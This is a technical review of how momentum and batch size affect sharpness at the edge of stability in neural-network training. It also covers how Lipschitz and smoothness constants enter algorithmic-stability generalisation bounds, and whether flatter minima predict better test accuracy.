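For plain SGD, Andreyev and Beneventano found that batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size they tried. Full-batch sharpness settled at a lower value, and smaller batches made that value lower. They also proved that, on locally quadratic losses, SGD becomes unstable if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin. It remained an open question what determines the gap between the two measures. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports an answer for plain SGD.

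Random variation in curvature seems to keep sharpness well below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD with three versions of gradient descent that used artificial noise. One version randomly reweighted the training examples, so the curvature still varied from step to step, and its sharpness levelled off well below 2/η. This did not happen in the other two, which added random noise only to the gradient.

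Andreyev and colleagues then added momentum. In most of their detailed runs, they trained a small network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared-error loss. With batches of up to about 16 images, batch sharpness levelled off near 2(1−β)/η for both heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum. With very large batches, it approached each method's full-batch limit. The table gives the plateaus for β = 0.9 and for plain SGD at two learning rates.

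| Method | Learning rate | Small-batch plateau | Large-batch plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 0.004 | 500 | 500 |
| Heavy-ball momentum | 0.004 | 50 | 950 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.004 | 50 | 339 |
| Plain SGD | 0.04 | 50 | 50 |

At the same learning rate, heavy-ball momentum lowers the curvature plateau tenfold with small batches and nearly doubles it with large ones. Between these extremes, the plateau rises gradually with batch size. Andreyev and colleagues place much of practical CIFAR-10 training in this intermediate range, where neither formula applies exactly. In one comparison, Nesterov momentum reached its large-batch plateau at a batch size almost ten times smaller than heavy-ball momentum did.

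The small-batch formula, 2(1−β)/η, equals 2 divided by the effective learning rate, η/(1−β). Plain SGD at that rate has the same plateau, as the last row of the table shows. In Andreyev and colleagues' matched runs with batches of four images, batch sharpness settled at about 200 both with and without momentum. So with small batches, momentum leads to flatter regions than plain SGD at the same learning rate, but plain SGD reaches the same flatness when its learning rate is raised to the effective rate.

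The two runs still produced different networks. The distance between their parameters was of the same order as the distance each had moved from its starting point, and their outputs on 10,000 test images differed too. Momentum could therefore affect test accuracy in this setting without changing the sharpness.

### A formula that joins the two regimes

Andreyev and colleagues explain the reversal with a one-parameter model. All the training examples have their minimum at the same point, but the curvature varies randomly between batches, with mean a and variance σ². A run counts as stable if its average squared distance from the minimum shrinks over time. The largest stable learning rate is given by

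1/η_max = a/(2(1+β)) + σ²/(2a(1−β))

If the curvature does not vary, only the first term remains, and the formula reduces to the full-batch limit. Momentum makes this term smaller, which allows a higher learning rate. The second term accounts for varying curvature. Momentum makes it larger because the errors from this variation do not alternate in sign, so they accumulate instead of cancelling.

Suppose the mean curvature, a, is 50. If the curvature doesn't vary between batches, adding momentum with β = 0.9 raises the largest stable learning rate from 0.04 to 0.076. If its standard deviation, σ, is also 50, momentum lowers the largest stable rate from 0.02 to 0.0038. Momentum leaves this rate unchanged when σ²/a² = (1−β)/(1+β), which is 1/19 at β = 0.9. Since the variance is roughly proportional to one over the batch size, momentum raises the largest stable rate only when batches are large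 enough.

For networks with many parameters, they prove that momentum has approximately the same stability condition as plain SGD at the effective learning rate, if the learning rate is small and the variation between batches dominates. The learning rate in their own runs may not be small enough. The proof omits terms that it bounds by roughly η²S²/(1−β)³. In a run with η = 0.01, β = 0.9 and batches of 16, the final sharpness S was 12.76, so the bound is about 16. The bound is crude, but 16 is far too large to ignore because the stability condition compares a total with 1.

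The theory also doesn't show directly that batch sharpness controls stability under momentum. It reduces momentum to plain SGD and then relies on the 2024 theorem. The one-parameter model explains how the plateau changes with β, but not why batch sharpness is the quantity that levels off there. With only one direction, batch sharpness in the 2026 definition is the mean curvature a, while the noise term in the formula depends on σ²/a.

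### Testing whether the plateau is a stability limit

A measure of curvature could level off for reasons unrelated to stability, so Andreyev and colleagues tested for this by changing the settings partway through training. If a run is at its stability limit, a small change that lowers the limit should trigger a catapult.

The baseline run used batches of 16, a learning rate of 0.004 and β = 0.9, for which batch sharpness is predicted to plateau at 50. Raising β to 0.95 at step 75,000 lowered the predicted plateau to 25. In a separate test, raising the learning rate to 0.0067 lowered it from 50 to about 30. Both changes caused a spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness settled near the new predicted value.

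Reducing the batch size also caused a catapult. This is the most informative of the tests because changing the batch size does not immediately affect the full training loss or its sharpness. Full-batch sharpness alone therefore cannot determine whether training is stable.

Changes in the other direction produced no catapult. Lowering β to 0.875 raises the predicted plateau to 62.5, and lowering the learning rate to 0.003 raises it to about 67. Batch sharpness started rising again in both cases. In a similar run with batches of 512, sharpness did not resume rising, which the researchers attribute to the network having almost finished training.

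These tests support the claim that small-batch momentum runs operate near a stability limit, but the evidence comes mainly from image classifiers no larger than ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). An appendix adds a vision transformer and some networks trained on SST (sentences from film reviews). Andreyev and colleagues leave the consequences for test performance to future work.

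### The conflict with the hidden penalty

Under the full-batch stability limit, momentum can settle at higher curvature, but its hidden penalty on steep gradients should lead it to flatter solutions. For example, a momentum run with β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.004 has the same effective learning rate as a plain run with a learning rate of 0.04. The curvature limit is 950 with momentum and 50 without, which is a 19-fold difference. The hidden penalty is also 19 times as strong with momentum. Both ratios are (1+β)/(1−β).

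The two arguments rest on different assumptions. The penalty comes from an approximation that assumes small steps, and Regis and Chewi point out that such analyses do not cover the oscillations at the edge of stability.

The stability limit accounts for oscillation, but it assumes full batches, constant hyperparameters and a loss that is close to quadratic over the length of a step. It is also only an upper bound on curvature, so raising it leads to a sharper solution only if progressive sharpening is strong enough to push the curvature past the original limit.

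The outcome therefore depends on how high the sharpness would rise if unrestrained. If it would peak at 30, both runs stay below their limits, and the penalty could make the momentum run slightly flatter. If it would peak at 300, sharpness levels off near 50 in the plain run but can keep rising towards 300 in the momentum run, less any reduction from the penalty. If it would peak above 950, sharpness should settle near 50 in the plain run and near 950 in the momentum run.

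The VGG classifier's peak of more than 2,000 suggests that standard image classifiers can belong to the last group. The full-batch momentum experiments by Cohen and colleagues also favour the stability argument. At the same learning rate, momentum with β = 0.9 makes the penalty 190 times as strong as it is without momentum, yet when β was raised, sharpness still rose to the higher stability limit. The penalty may still have influenced the path.

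With small batches, the two arguments largely agree. The plateau and the part of the hidden penalty that acts on gradient noise both depend on the effective learning rate, so both arguments imply that momentum itself adds little flatness when effective learning rates match.

The intermediate range is harder to judge. Ghosh and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 640 images, which may fall in this range, but they did not measure sharpness, so their results cannot show which effect was stronger.

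### How momentum enlarges catapults

Phunyaphibarn and colleagues found that full-batch training with momentum does not always settle at its higher sharpness limit, because unusually large catapults can leave the sharpness far below it. They propose that momentum prolongs self-stabilisation, in which the parameters drift towards lower sharpness while oscillating along the sharpest direction. The drift has a steady direction, so momentum builds it up, and it continues after the sharpness has fallen below the limit. Momentum also makes the oscillation last longer, which adds to the drift.

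A toy network with two parameters and the loss ½u²v², for u ≥ 0, shows how oscillation can reduce sharpness. Every point with v = 0 is a minimum with sharpness u². The gradient for u is uv², which is positive on both sides of this valley, so when v oscillates around zero, every bounce reduces u and with it the sharpness.

The runs started at u = 10, where the sharpness is 100, with a stability limit of 99.5. Under plain gradient descent, the path was roughly symmetric about the limit, so the sharpness ended at about 99. With β = 0.9 and the same stability limit, the sharpness fell 3.89 times as far, to about 96, which is still only about 4% below its starting value.

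Two further runs used momentum for part of training and plain gradient descent for the rest. One used momentum only before the sharpness crossed the limit, and the other only after. Both reduced sharpness more than plain gradient descent alone, and using momentum after the crossing reduced it more than using it before. Using momentum throughout reduced it most. The order was the same in a larger model, which supports both parts of the proposed mechanism.

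Phunyaphibarn and colleagues argue that the learning rate cannot explain the result, because they raised it for momentum by a factor of only 1.9, which is less than 3.89. But the effective learning rate was 19 times as high. Plain gradient descent cannot provide a clean comparison at that rate, since its sharpness limit would be about 5, far below the starting sharpness of 100. The experiment shows that momentum allows long steps in steady directions and short steps in directions where the run is bouncing, a combination that plain gradient descent cannot use.

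The paper also proves a lower bound on the fall in sharpness. The bound depends on quantities known only after running the optimiser, so it helps to explain a catapult but does not predict its size from the initial settings. For plain gradient descent, the paper proves that the fall shrinks towards zero as the starting point approaches the limit, but it has no corresponding result for momentum.

### Catapults and test loss

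Test loss improved most clearly in a linear diagonal network, where each coefficient is u² − v². Lyu and colleagues analysed the same kind of model. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues trained theirs on 50 examples with 100 inputs each, and only five of the true coefficients were non-zero. They started all the parameters at the same value α. A small α favours sparse solutions, which suit this problem.

The learning rate started near zero and increased gradually, a common practice called warmup. This lowered the stability limit until it met the sharpness. Plain gradient descent then had a series of small catapults, and its sharpness fell in steps, just below the falling limit. With momentum (β = 0.9), the sharpness fell drastically, to well below the final limit.

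With both methods, the test loss at first increased with α. It then levelled off under plain gradient descent, but under momentum it dropped abruptly to near zero once α passed a threshold. Higher final learning rates lowered this threshold.

Below the threshold, momentum did not improve the test loss. Both methods used the same learning rate, so the limit was 1.9 times as high with momentum, and a starting point that caused a catapult under plain gradient descent might not cause one with momentum. This result weakens any general claim that momentum finds better solutions by finding flatter ones, because the benefit depended on triggering the instability.

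This particular model also gives a reason to expect flatness to help. At a solution, the total curvature over all directions grows with the sum of u² + v² across the inputs. That sum is at least the sum of the absolute coefficients, so flat solutions tend to have small coefficients, which favours sparsity.

Large catapults can also overshoot flat minima. Above the threshold, the test loss gradually rose again as α increased further, and Phunyaphibarn and colleagues suggest overshooting as the cause. They illustrate this with the loss ½(u² − v² − 1)², whose flattest minimum with u > 0 is at u = 1 and v = 0. With β = 0.99, the run passed that point and ended at a sharper minimum.

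In fully connected networks trained on subsets of 1,000 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, momentum again reduced sharpness further below the stability limit than plain gradient descent did. The learning rates gave both methods the same limit. With momentum, a small excess over the limit quickly caused a catapult, whereas with plain gradient descent, sharpness sometimes hovered above the limit. The effect appeared with both squared error and cross-entropy, and in ResNet-20, a deeper image classifier.

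After the large catapults, the sharpness rose again with 5,000 images and β = 0.9, so the extra flatness was partly temporary. It did not rise again with 1,000 images, and the researchers suspect this is because units had switched off permanently. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, momentum's large catapults switched off more units than plain gradient descent did, so some of the extra flatness may come from lost capacity.

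Phunyaphibarn and colleagues acknowledge that the flatter minima did not always generalise better. It is also unclear how far the mechanism extends to the largest models. Large language models also show sudden loss spikes during training, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem whether those spikes are catapults.

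## What Lipschitz and smoothness constants do in generalisation bounds

Even where momentum leads training to smoother regions, accuracy improves only if smoothness helps on new data. Upper bounds on the generalisation gap give one mathematical reason to expect that it does. Many of these bounds contain the Lipschitz constant M and the smoothness constant L, and they usually shrink when the constants do. The bounds in this section rest on algorithmic stability, which measures how little a training method's output changes when one training example changes.

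### Why stability limits the gap

Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced the version known as uniform stability in 2002, and Hardt and colleagues adapted it to randomised methods such as SGD. A method A is ε-uniformly stable if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in at most one example, and for every example z,

E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

where A(S) is the network that the method produces from S, and E is the average over the method's random choices.

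The expected gap between training and test loss is then at most ε. Replacing a training example z in S with a fresh example z′ gives S′. By symmetry, the network trained on S′ has the same average loss on z′ as the network trained on S has on z, which is the expected training loss. The network trained on S has never seen z′, so its average loss on z′ is the expected test loss. The two networks' datasets differ in only one example, so by stability, their average losses on z′ differ by at most ε.

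### How two runs drift apart

To find ε for SGD, Hardt and colleagues compare two runs, one on S and one on S′. Both start from the same parameters and, at each step, use the example at the same randomly chosen position. With n examples, each step has a 1/n chance of picking the position where the datasets differ.

When the runs hit that position, they follow different gradients. Neither gradient is longer than M, so the distance between the runs grows by at most 2ηM. At every other position the runs use the same example, and the effect depends on curvature. In a direction with curvature a, the step multiplies the distance by |1 − ηa|. A convex loss never curves downwards, so a lies between 0 and L, and the distance cannot grow if η ≤ 2/L. The expected distance after K steps is therefore at most 2M/n times the sum of the learning rates. Since the loss changes by at most M per unit of distance,

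ε ≤ (2M²/n) × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_K)

With M = 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, one pass through the data (K = n) gives a bound of 0.02 and ten passes give 0.2. Halving M cuts the bound to a quarter. L appears only in the condition η ≤ 2/L, so a smoother convex loss permits larger steps but does not tighten the bound for a given learning rate. Networks that train at the edge of stability may violate this condition, because the largest curvature of their loss stays close to 2/η.

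If every example's loss also has curvature of at least μ in all directions, each shared step brings the runs' parameters closer together. The bound then becomes 2M²/(μn) for η ≤ 1/L, however long training lasts.

### The role of L without convexity

Neural-network losses also curve downwards in places, where a shared step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηL. With L = 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, 10,000 such steps would multiply it by about 10⁴³, which makes the bound useless.

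Hardt and colleagues avoid this in two ways. They require the learning rate at step t to be at most c/t for some constant c, which reduces the worst-case growth to roughly K^(cL). They also use the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it meets the differing example. The chance of meeting it in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and until then the runs are identical. By the time they separate, the learning rate is already small. For losses between 0 and 1, the best choice of t₀ gives approximately

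ε ≤ (1 + 1/(cL))/(n − 1) × (2cM²)^(1/(cL+1)) × K^(cL/(cL+1))

With c = 1, the last factor is K^(L/(L+1)). The table shows this factor and the whole bound for K = 10,000, M = 1 and n = 50,000.

| L | K^(L/(L+1)) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,329 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0057 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.00095 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.0044 |

This is fairly direct theoretical support for the idea that smoothness helps, because L controls how much an early difference between the runs can grow. Reducing L from 1 to 0.1 cuts the last factor 43-fold but the whole bound only sixfold, because 1/(cL) rises. At L = 0.01 the formula gives a larger value than at L = 0.1. This increase is an artefact of the proof, since a loss with L = 0.01 also satisfies the smoothness condition with L = 0.1, and so the bound of 0.00095 still applies.

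Full-batch training uses the differing example from the first step, so the argument about the delay does not apply. Hardt and colleagues could not prove that full-batch training is reasonably stable on non-convex losses. Their theorem therefore does not cover the full-batch runs in which momentum produced large catapults.

### What momentum does to the drift

Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might harm generalisation partly because momentum methods are less robust to noise than plain gradient methods in convex optimisation. *On the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* tests the idea on a one-parameter convex loss, f(w; z) = ±Mw + c_z, with w between −1 and 1 and c_z a constant. Every example in one dataset has slope +M, while the other dataset has one example with slope −M.

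Each time the runs draw that example, they move apart by 2ηM, and momentum then repeats a share β of the difference, then β², and so on. With a constant learning rate, the average difference in loss after K steps is

(2ηM²/n) × (K + (K−1)β + (K−2)β² + … + β^(K−1))

Without momentum the sum is K, and the expression equals the convex bound for plain SGD. With β = 0.9 and K = 1,000 the sum is 9,910, almost ten times as large. The ratio of the sum to K approaches 1/(1−β) as training continues, so on this loss momentum reduces stability as much as raising plain SGD's learning rate to the effective rate.

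The abstract describes the stability gap as unbounded over multiple epochs (passes through the data). The expression does grow without limit if K grows faster than n at a constant learning rate. A footnote states that the same happens with any momentum factor, and setting β to zero confirms this for plain SGD. The example is therefore stronger evidence against long training at a constant learning rate than against momentum.

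The word "unbounded" also conflicts with the proof's assumption that the parameter w stays between −1 and 1. The run on the first dataset can therefore move w a distance of at most 2. Substituting that distance into the expression gives a difference of at most 4M/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The difference can be unbounded only if w can range over the whole real line.

For the same loss, the paper also proves that under ordinary momentum with any β below 1, the difference vanishes as n grows, provided the sum of the learning rates grows more slowly than n. A later corollary gives a lower bound proportional to K/n for every positive β, even with decaying learning rates. For β below 1, this contradicts the earlier result. With a learning rate of 1/t, for instance, the proof of the earlier result gives an upper bound proportional to (log K)/n. The lower bound can hold at β = 1, where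 the weight on old gradients does not decay.

### Using momentum only early in training

As a remedy, the paper proposes using momentum for the first part of training and then switching to plain SGD. For smooth losses that may be non-convex, with a learning rate of c/t and cL below 1, the paper proves a bound of order e^β K^(cL)/n. Momentum has to stop after a number of steps that grows more slowly than K. The bound then approaches zero as the dataset grows, even if K grows somewhat faster than n.

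If momentum stays on for a fixed share of several passes, the bound no longer vanishes. The paper concludes that the method may then fail to be uniformly stable, but a large upper bound does not show this. Much of the bound's size comes from the proof, which treats momentum as pushing the two runs apart at every step and multiplies their distance by at least 1 + 2β. At β = 0.9, the factor is 2.8 per step, or nearly 30,000 over ten steps. On the straight-line loss, the same momentum increases the drift at most tenfold.

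In their summary of generalisation results, Wang and Choromanska list a bound of the same form for SGD with momentum but omit the condition that momentum stops early. A reader could wrongly infer that using momentum at β = 0.9 throughout training multiplies the bound by only e^0.9, about 2.5.

For losses that curve upwards by at least μ everywhere, the paper's theorem covers momentum used throughout training, but only if β is below ηLμ/(3(L+μ)). The theorem also limits the learning rate η to 2/(L+μ), so β must be below 1/6 for any L and μ, far below the usual 0.9.

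### A stability proof for ordinary momentum

In May 2026, Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, proved a bound for every β from 0 up to but not including 1. They assume that each example's loss is convex, non-negative and L-smooth, and they do not need a finite M. Instead of the worst case over datasets, they bound the average squared distance between the final parameters of two runs when a fresh example takes the place of one training example. With h for the effective learning rate η/(1−β), their heavy-ball bound is

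(8eLh²/n) × (2(1+β)²/(1−β) + K/n) × (sum of the expected training losses over the K steps)

where e is Euler's number, about 2.718.

At a fixed learning rate η, this bound rises with β. Lei and colleagues conclude that momentum worsens stability by at most a factor of order (1−β)^(−3/2), which is about 32 at β = 0.9. But in this comparison, the momentum run has ten times the effective learning rate of plain SGD. If h is the same in both runs, only the first term in the middle bracket depends on β. That bracket is 2 + K/n for plain SGD and 72.2 + K/n at β = 0.9. If the training losses are also the same, the momentum bound is 24 times the plain SGD bound after one pass, 1.7 times after 100 passes and 1.07 times after 1,000.

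Momentum loosens this bound, though at matched effective learning rates the relative increase shrinks with longer training. The looser bound may not mean that momentum generalises worse. On the linear loss, momentum at a matched effective learning rate causes slightly less drift than plain SGD, because its running sum of gradients takes time to build up.

The theorem also requires very small steps. For L = 1 and β = 0.9, the learning rate can be at most 0.0025, an effective rate of 0.025. Plain SGD can use rates up to 0.33.

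This result is compatible with the earlier counterexample because the proof requires a non-negative loss, and a sloping straight line eventually goes below zero. A non-negative L-smooth loss satisfies ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Lf, so its gradient must be small wherever the loss is small. A straight line has L = 0 and a gradient of length M, so it violates the inequality.

The two papers also agree more than their titles and abstracts suggest. The 2026 bound grows with K too, and Lei and colleagues control it by choosing a learning rate that falls as the planned number of steps rises. If the best achievable test loss is a fixed positive number, the sum of these learning rates grows like √n. This is slower than n, so it meets the condition under which the earlier paper found ordinary momentum stable.

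With that choice, Lei and colleagues show that the expected test loss exceeds the best achievable loss by an amount of order 1/√n. Plain SGD has the same rate, which is the best possible in general. Momentum therefore does not worsen the rate in this setting, but the result does not show an advantage over plain SGD.

In 2021, Amit Attia and Tomer Koren proved another negative result for a different method, full-batch Nesterov momentum with β rising towards 1 during training. They constructed a convex problem on which the drift grows exponentially. Their result uses the worst-case measure of stability, whereas Lei and colleagues study random examples and an average measure.

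### Constants fixed before training

None of these theorems can show that momentum makes the loss smoother, because each takes the constants M and L as given before training starts. The momentum factor enters the bounds separately, through how past gradients add to the drift. Researchers have extended stability bounds to federated learning, where the constants are also assumptions about the losses.

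A bound could in principle be tighter for an optimiser that stays in a smoother region. Hardt and colleagues note that M could vary from step to step, and that gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient, directly lowers M. A tighter bound for momentum would require a proof that momentum keeps both runs where gradients are shorter or curvature is lower.

The bound by Lei and colleagues depends on the optimisation path because it includes the sum of training losses along that path. If momentum reduces the training loss faster, the sum is smaller and the bound is tighter, even with L unchanged.

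### Bounds for smoothed losses

Some training methods do change L, because they replace the loss with a smoother one. LPF-SGD averages the loss over random Gaussian displacements of the parameters, with standard deviation σ in each direction. If the original loss has Lipschitz constant M, the averaged loss has a smoothness constant of at most M/σ. When σ exceeds M/L, this is an improvement on L. Putting M/σ in place of L in the factor K^(L/(L+1)) gives the ratio in Wang and Choromanska's survey:

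(bound for LPF-SGD)/(bound for SGD) ≲ K^(1/(L+1) − 1/(M/σ+1))

For M = 1, L = 10, σ = 1 and K = 10,000, the ratio is about 0.023. The survey gives a similar formula for SmoothOut, which shifts each of the d parameters by a uniform random amount between −a and a. The new smoothness constant is then M√d/a, although the printed ratio has σ where a seems to be meant.

This improvement requires very large displacements. In a network with a million parameters, Gaussian noise with σ = 1 moves the parameters a typical distance of 1,000. Even the smallest useful value in the example, σ = 0.1, moves them 100. SmoothOut with the same M and L would need *a* to exceed 100 for every parameter. Averaging over such distant networks could raise the training loss, which a bound on the gap does not account for.

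For Entropy-SGD, which favours wide valleys by rewarding local entropy, the survey gives a ratio of (M/K)^L. With M = 1, L = 10 and K = 10,000, this is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is not a credible estimate of the ratio between two measured generalisation gaps. All of these expressions divide one upper bound by another and omit constant factors. They also offer little support for momentum, because it does not replace the loss in this way.

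### The slope of the loss function itself

The "Lipschitz constant of the loss" can also be defined with respect to the network's predictions. *Lipschitzness Effect of a Loss Function on Generalization Performance* (Lashkari and Gheibi, 2023) defines γ as the most the loss can change per unit change in the network's output, with the correct answer held fixed. Its theorems link a smaller γ and a smaller maximum loss to a tighter bound on the generalisation gap for networks trained with Adam or AdamW.

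They test this on estimating people's ages from photographs, where the network outputs a probability for each age. The standard loss for this task, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows steeper without limit as the probability of a correct age approaches zero, so its γ is finite only with a minimum probability, such as 10⁻¹⁰. The alternative is the generalised Jeffries–Matusita distance, which in the recommended setting is the sum of (√y − √ŷ)² over all ages, where y is the target probability and ŷ the predicted one.

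The slope of this second loss, 1 − √(y/ŷ), also grows without limit as ŷ approaches zero, although Lashkari and Gheibi state that the loss does not have the same problem. The growth is much slower, and at y = 0.5 and ŷ = 10⁻¹⁰ the slope's size is about 70,000, compared with 5 billion for KL divergence. Lashkari and Gheibi report better generalisation with the second loss when the training and test photographs come from different sources.

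A small γ does not guarantee a small M. By the chain rule, the gradient in the parameters is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. If a model predicts wx and the input x is 10, the gradient of the loss with respect to w can be as large as 10γ. One of Lashkari and Gheibi's lemmas bounds the length of Adam's averaged gradient by γ, which also requires that the output change by at most one unit per unit of movement in the parameters.

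The choice of loss function sets γ, so adding or removing momentum leaves it unchanged.

### Bounds and measured gaps

Hardt and colleagues found support for their proposed mechanism by training pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and the Penn Treebank (English text). The distance between the paired networks tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap, and halving the learning rate typically halved the gap. The networks also diverged more when the differing example appeared early in training than when it appeared late.

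The predicted size was far too large. The distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth, and Hardt and colleagues call their bounds pessimistic. The proof assumes the greatest possible expansion at every shared step, whereas a real loss curves upwards in many directions, which brings the runs closer together. The proof also uses the steepest gradient anywhere, although gradients often shrink as the network fits its data.

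Realistic values of L make the non-convex bound almost vacuous. L is at least as large as any sharpness the network reaches, and the VGG classifier in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues reached a sharpness above 2,200. With L = 2,200, c = 1, M = 1 and 50,000 examples, the bound after one pass is 0.996 for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Setting c to 1/2,200 would reduce the bound, but the learning rates over 10,000 steps would then sum to less than 0.005, compared with 1,000 for a constant rate of 0.1, and the weights would barely change.

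Wang and Choromanska acknowledge this mismatch. Practitioners lower the learning rate much more slowly than 1/t, because a rapid decrease can end learning too early. Many networks' losses also have kinks, so they have no finite L, although smooth alternatives to the usual units avoid this.

A method with a smaller upper bound on its generalisation gap can still have a larger gap than another method, even when both bounds are valid. For example, method A could have a gap of 0.02 and a bound of 0.5, while method B has a gap of 0.03 and a bound of 0.1. A method with a learning rate of zero learns nothing, yet it has the best possible bound because its output never depends on the data.

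The generalisation gap can also change while performance on new data stays the same. *On the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* describes ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, with momentum of 0.9 for the first part and none afterwards. The gap was smallest when momentum lasted for 50 epochs, but changing when momentum stopped did not affect the loss on held-out images.

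A uniform stability bound applies to a training method and its settings, not to an individual network. It limits the generalisation gap averaged over possible datasets and random choices, so two runs with the same settings have the same bound even if they end at minima of different sharpness.

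## Whether flatter minima predict better test accuracy

Researchers test whether flatness itself is associated with good generalisation by measuring the sharpness of trained networks and comparing it with their test accuracy. Flatter networks often do better among similar training runs, but the relationship weakens or even reverses when the comparison includes different training methods or newer kinds of network.

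### The case for flat minima

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), they relied on the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to write down. At a flat minimum, the parameters can be rounded coarsely with little increase in error. If the loss is ½aw², where a is the curvature, it rises by less than ε when w is within √(2ε/a) of zero. A minimum with 100 times the curvature therefore needs ten times the precision, or about 3.3 more bits per parameter. A model that needs fewer bits has less room to memorise the peculiarities of its training examples.

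Another argument for flat minima treats the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) repeats this intuition. If the training loss near a minimum is ½ax² and the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1, a network at the training minimum has an extra test loss of 0.02 if a = 4, but 2 if a = 400.

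PAC-Bayes bounds make the case more rigorous. They apply to a network whose parameters receive random noise, here with standard deviation σ in each direction. If w₀ is a reference point chosen before training, such as the starting parameters, then with high probability

average error on new data ≤ average training error + √(‖w − w₀‖²/(4σ²n))

where n is the number of training examples, both averages are over the noise, and small logarithmic terms are left out. A flat minimum tolerates a larger σ before the training error rises. With 50,000 examples and a distance of 10 from w₀, the last term is 0.22 for σ = 0.1 and 0.45 for σ = 0.05. The bound covers the noisy network and not the trained one, and it depends on the ratio of distance to noise. A minimum that is twice as tolerant but twice as far from w₀ gains nothing.

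*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived interest in the idea. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks with the Adam optimiser at two batch sizes, 256 examples and a tenth of the training set. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss within a small box around the final parameters, expressed as a percentage of one plus the loss at those parameters.

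| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch (%) | Test accuracy, large batch (%) | Box sharpness, small batch | Box sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 8.7 | 925 |
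| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 12.8 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues found that small batches led to flatter minima and higher test accuracy than large batches in all six cases they tested. They suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes training out of narrow valleys, while large-batch training stays in the first narrow valley it reaches.

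However, larger increases in sharpness did not always come with larger drops in accuracy. On MNIST, large batches made the minimum 167 times as sharp and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while for the shallow network on CIFAR-100 they made it nearly nine times as sharp and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) points out another difference between the runs, which is that the small-batch ones ended farther from their starting points. When Keskar and colleagues tried remedies such as data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), large-batch accuracy improved but the minima remained relatively sharp.

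Later work also questioned whether large batches are inherently worse. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), one group attributed the accuracy gap to large-batch training making fewer updates, and closed it by adjusting the number of updates. Another group used a higher learning rate with warmup and lost no accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images.

### Forty measures compared

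*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest correlational evidence that flatness predicts generalisation. The team trained networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including the learning rate, batch size, dropout and optimiser. This gave 2,187 combinations, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000 trained networks. Every run stopped at about the same training loss, and most of the networks labelled more than 99% of their training images correctly, so a smaller generalisation gap in this study nearly always means higher test accuracy.

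"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" used Kendall's rank correlation τ to test how well each of about 40 measures ranked networks by generalisation gap. τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Among the main measures, the best was a version of sharpness that scales the disturbance of each parameter to the parameter's size. Its τ was 0.484, which means it put about 74% of pairs of networks in the right order. Sharpness without this scaling scored 0.400, and the length of the parameter vector scored 0.073.

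A measure can still reach a correlation of this size by tracking only one setting of the network. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that depended only on depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.362. They therefore also varied one setting at a time and averaged the correlations. On this stricter test, the depth-only measure scores 0.11 and scaled sharpness scores 0.516.

The individual results behind that average vary widely. Scaled sharpness predicted the effects of learning rate (0.762) and weight decay (0.741) well, but the effect of dropout poorly (0.148). It scored 0.297 for the choice of optimiser, the comparison closest to adding momentum, which means it put about 65% of pairs in the right order. This score is better than it looks, because the optimisers produced similar gaps. Even a ranking by the true gap plus random errors of about two percentage points scored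 only 0.374.

A measure that predicts well on average can still fail consistently in some settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, and required each one to work across many separate training environments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one environment.

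A correlation between sharpness and test accuracy also doesn't show that one causes the other, a problem Jiang and colleagues discuss. A higher learning rate might lower sharpness and separately improve accuracy, which would make the two correlated even if neither affects the other.

### Changing the sharpness without changing the network

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α, so multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing the weights in the next layer by α leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

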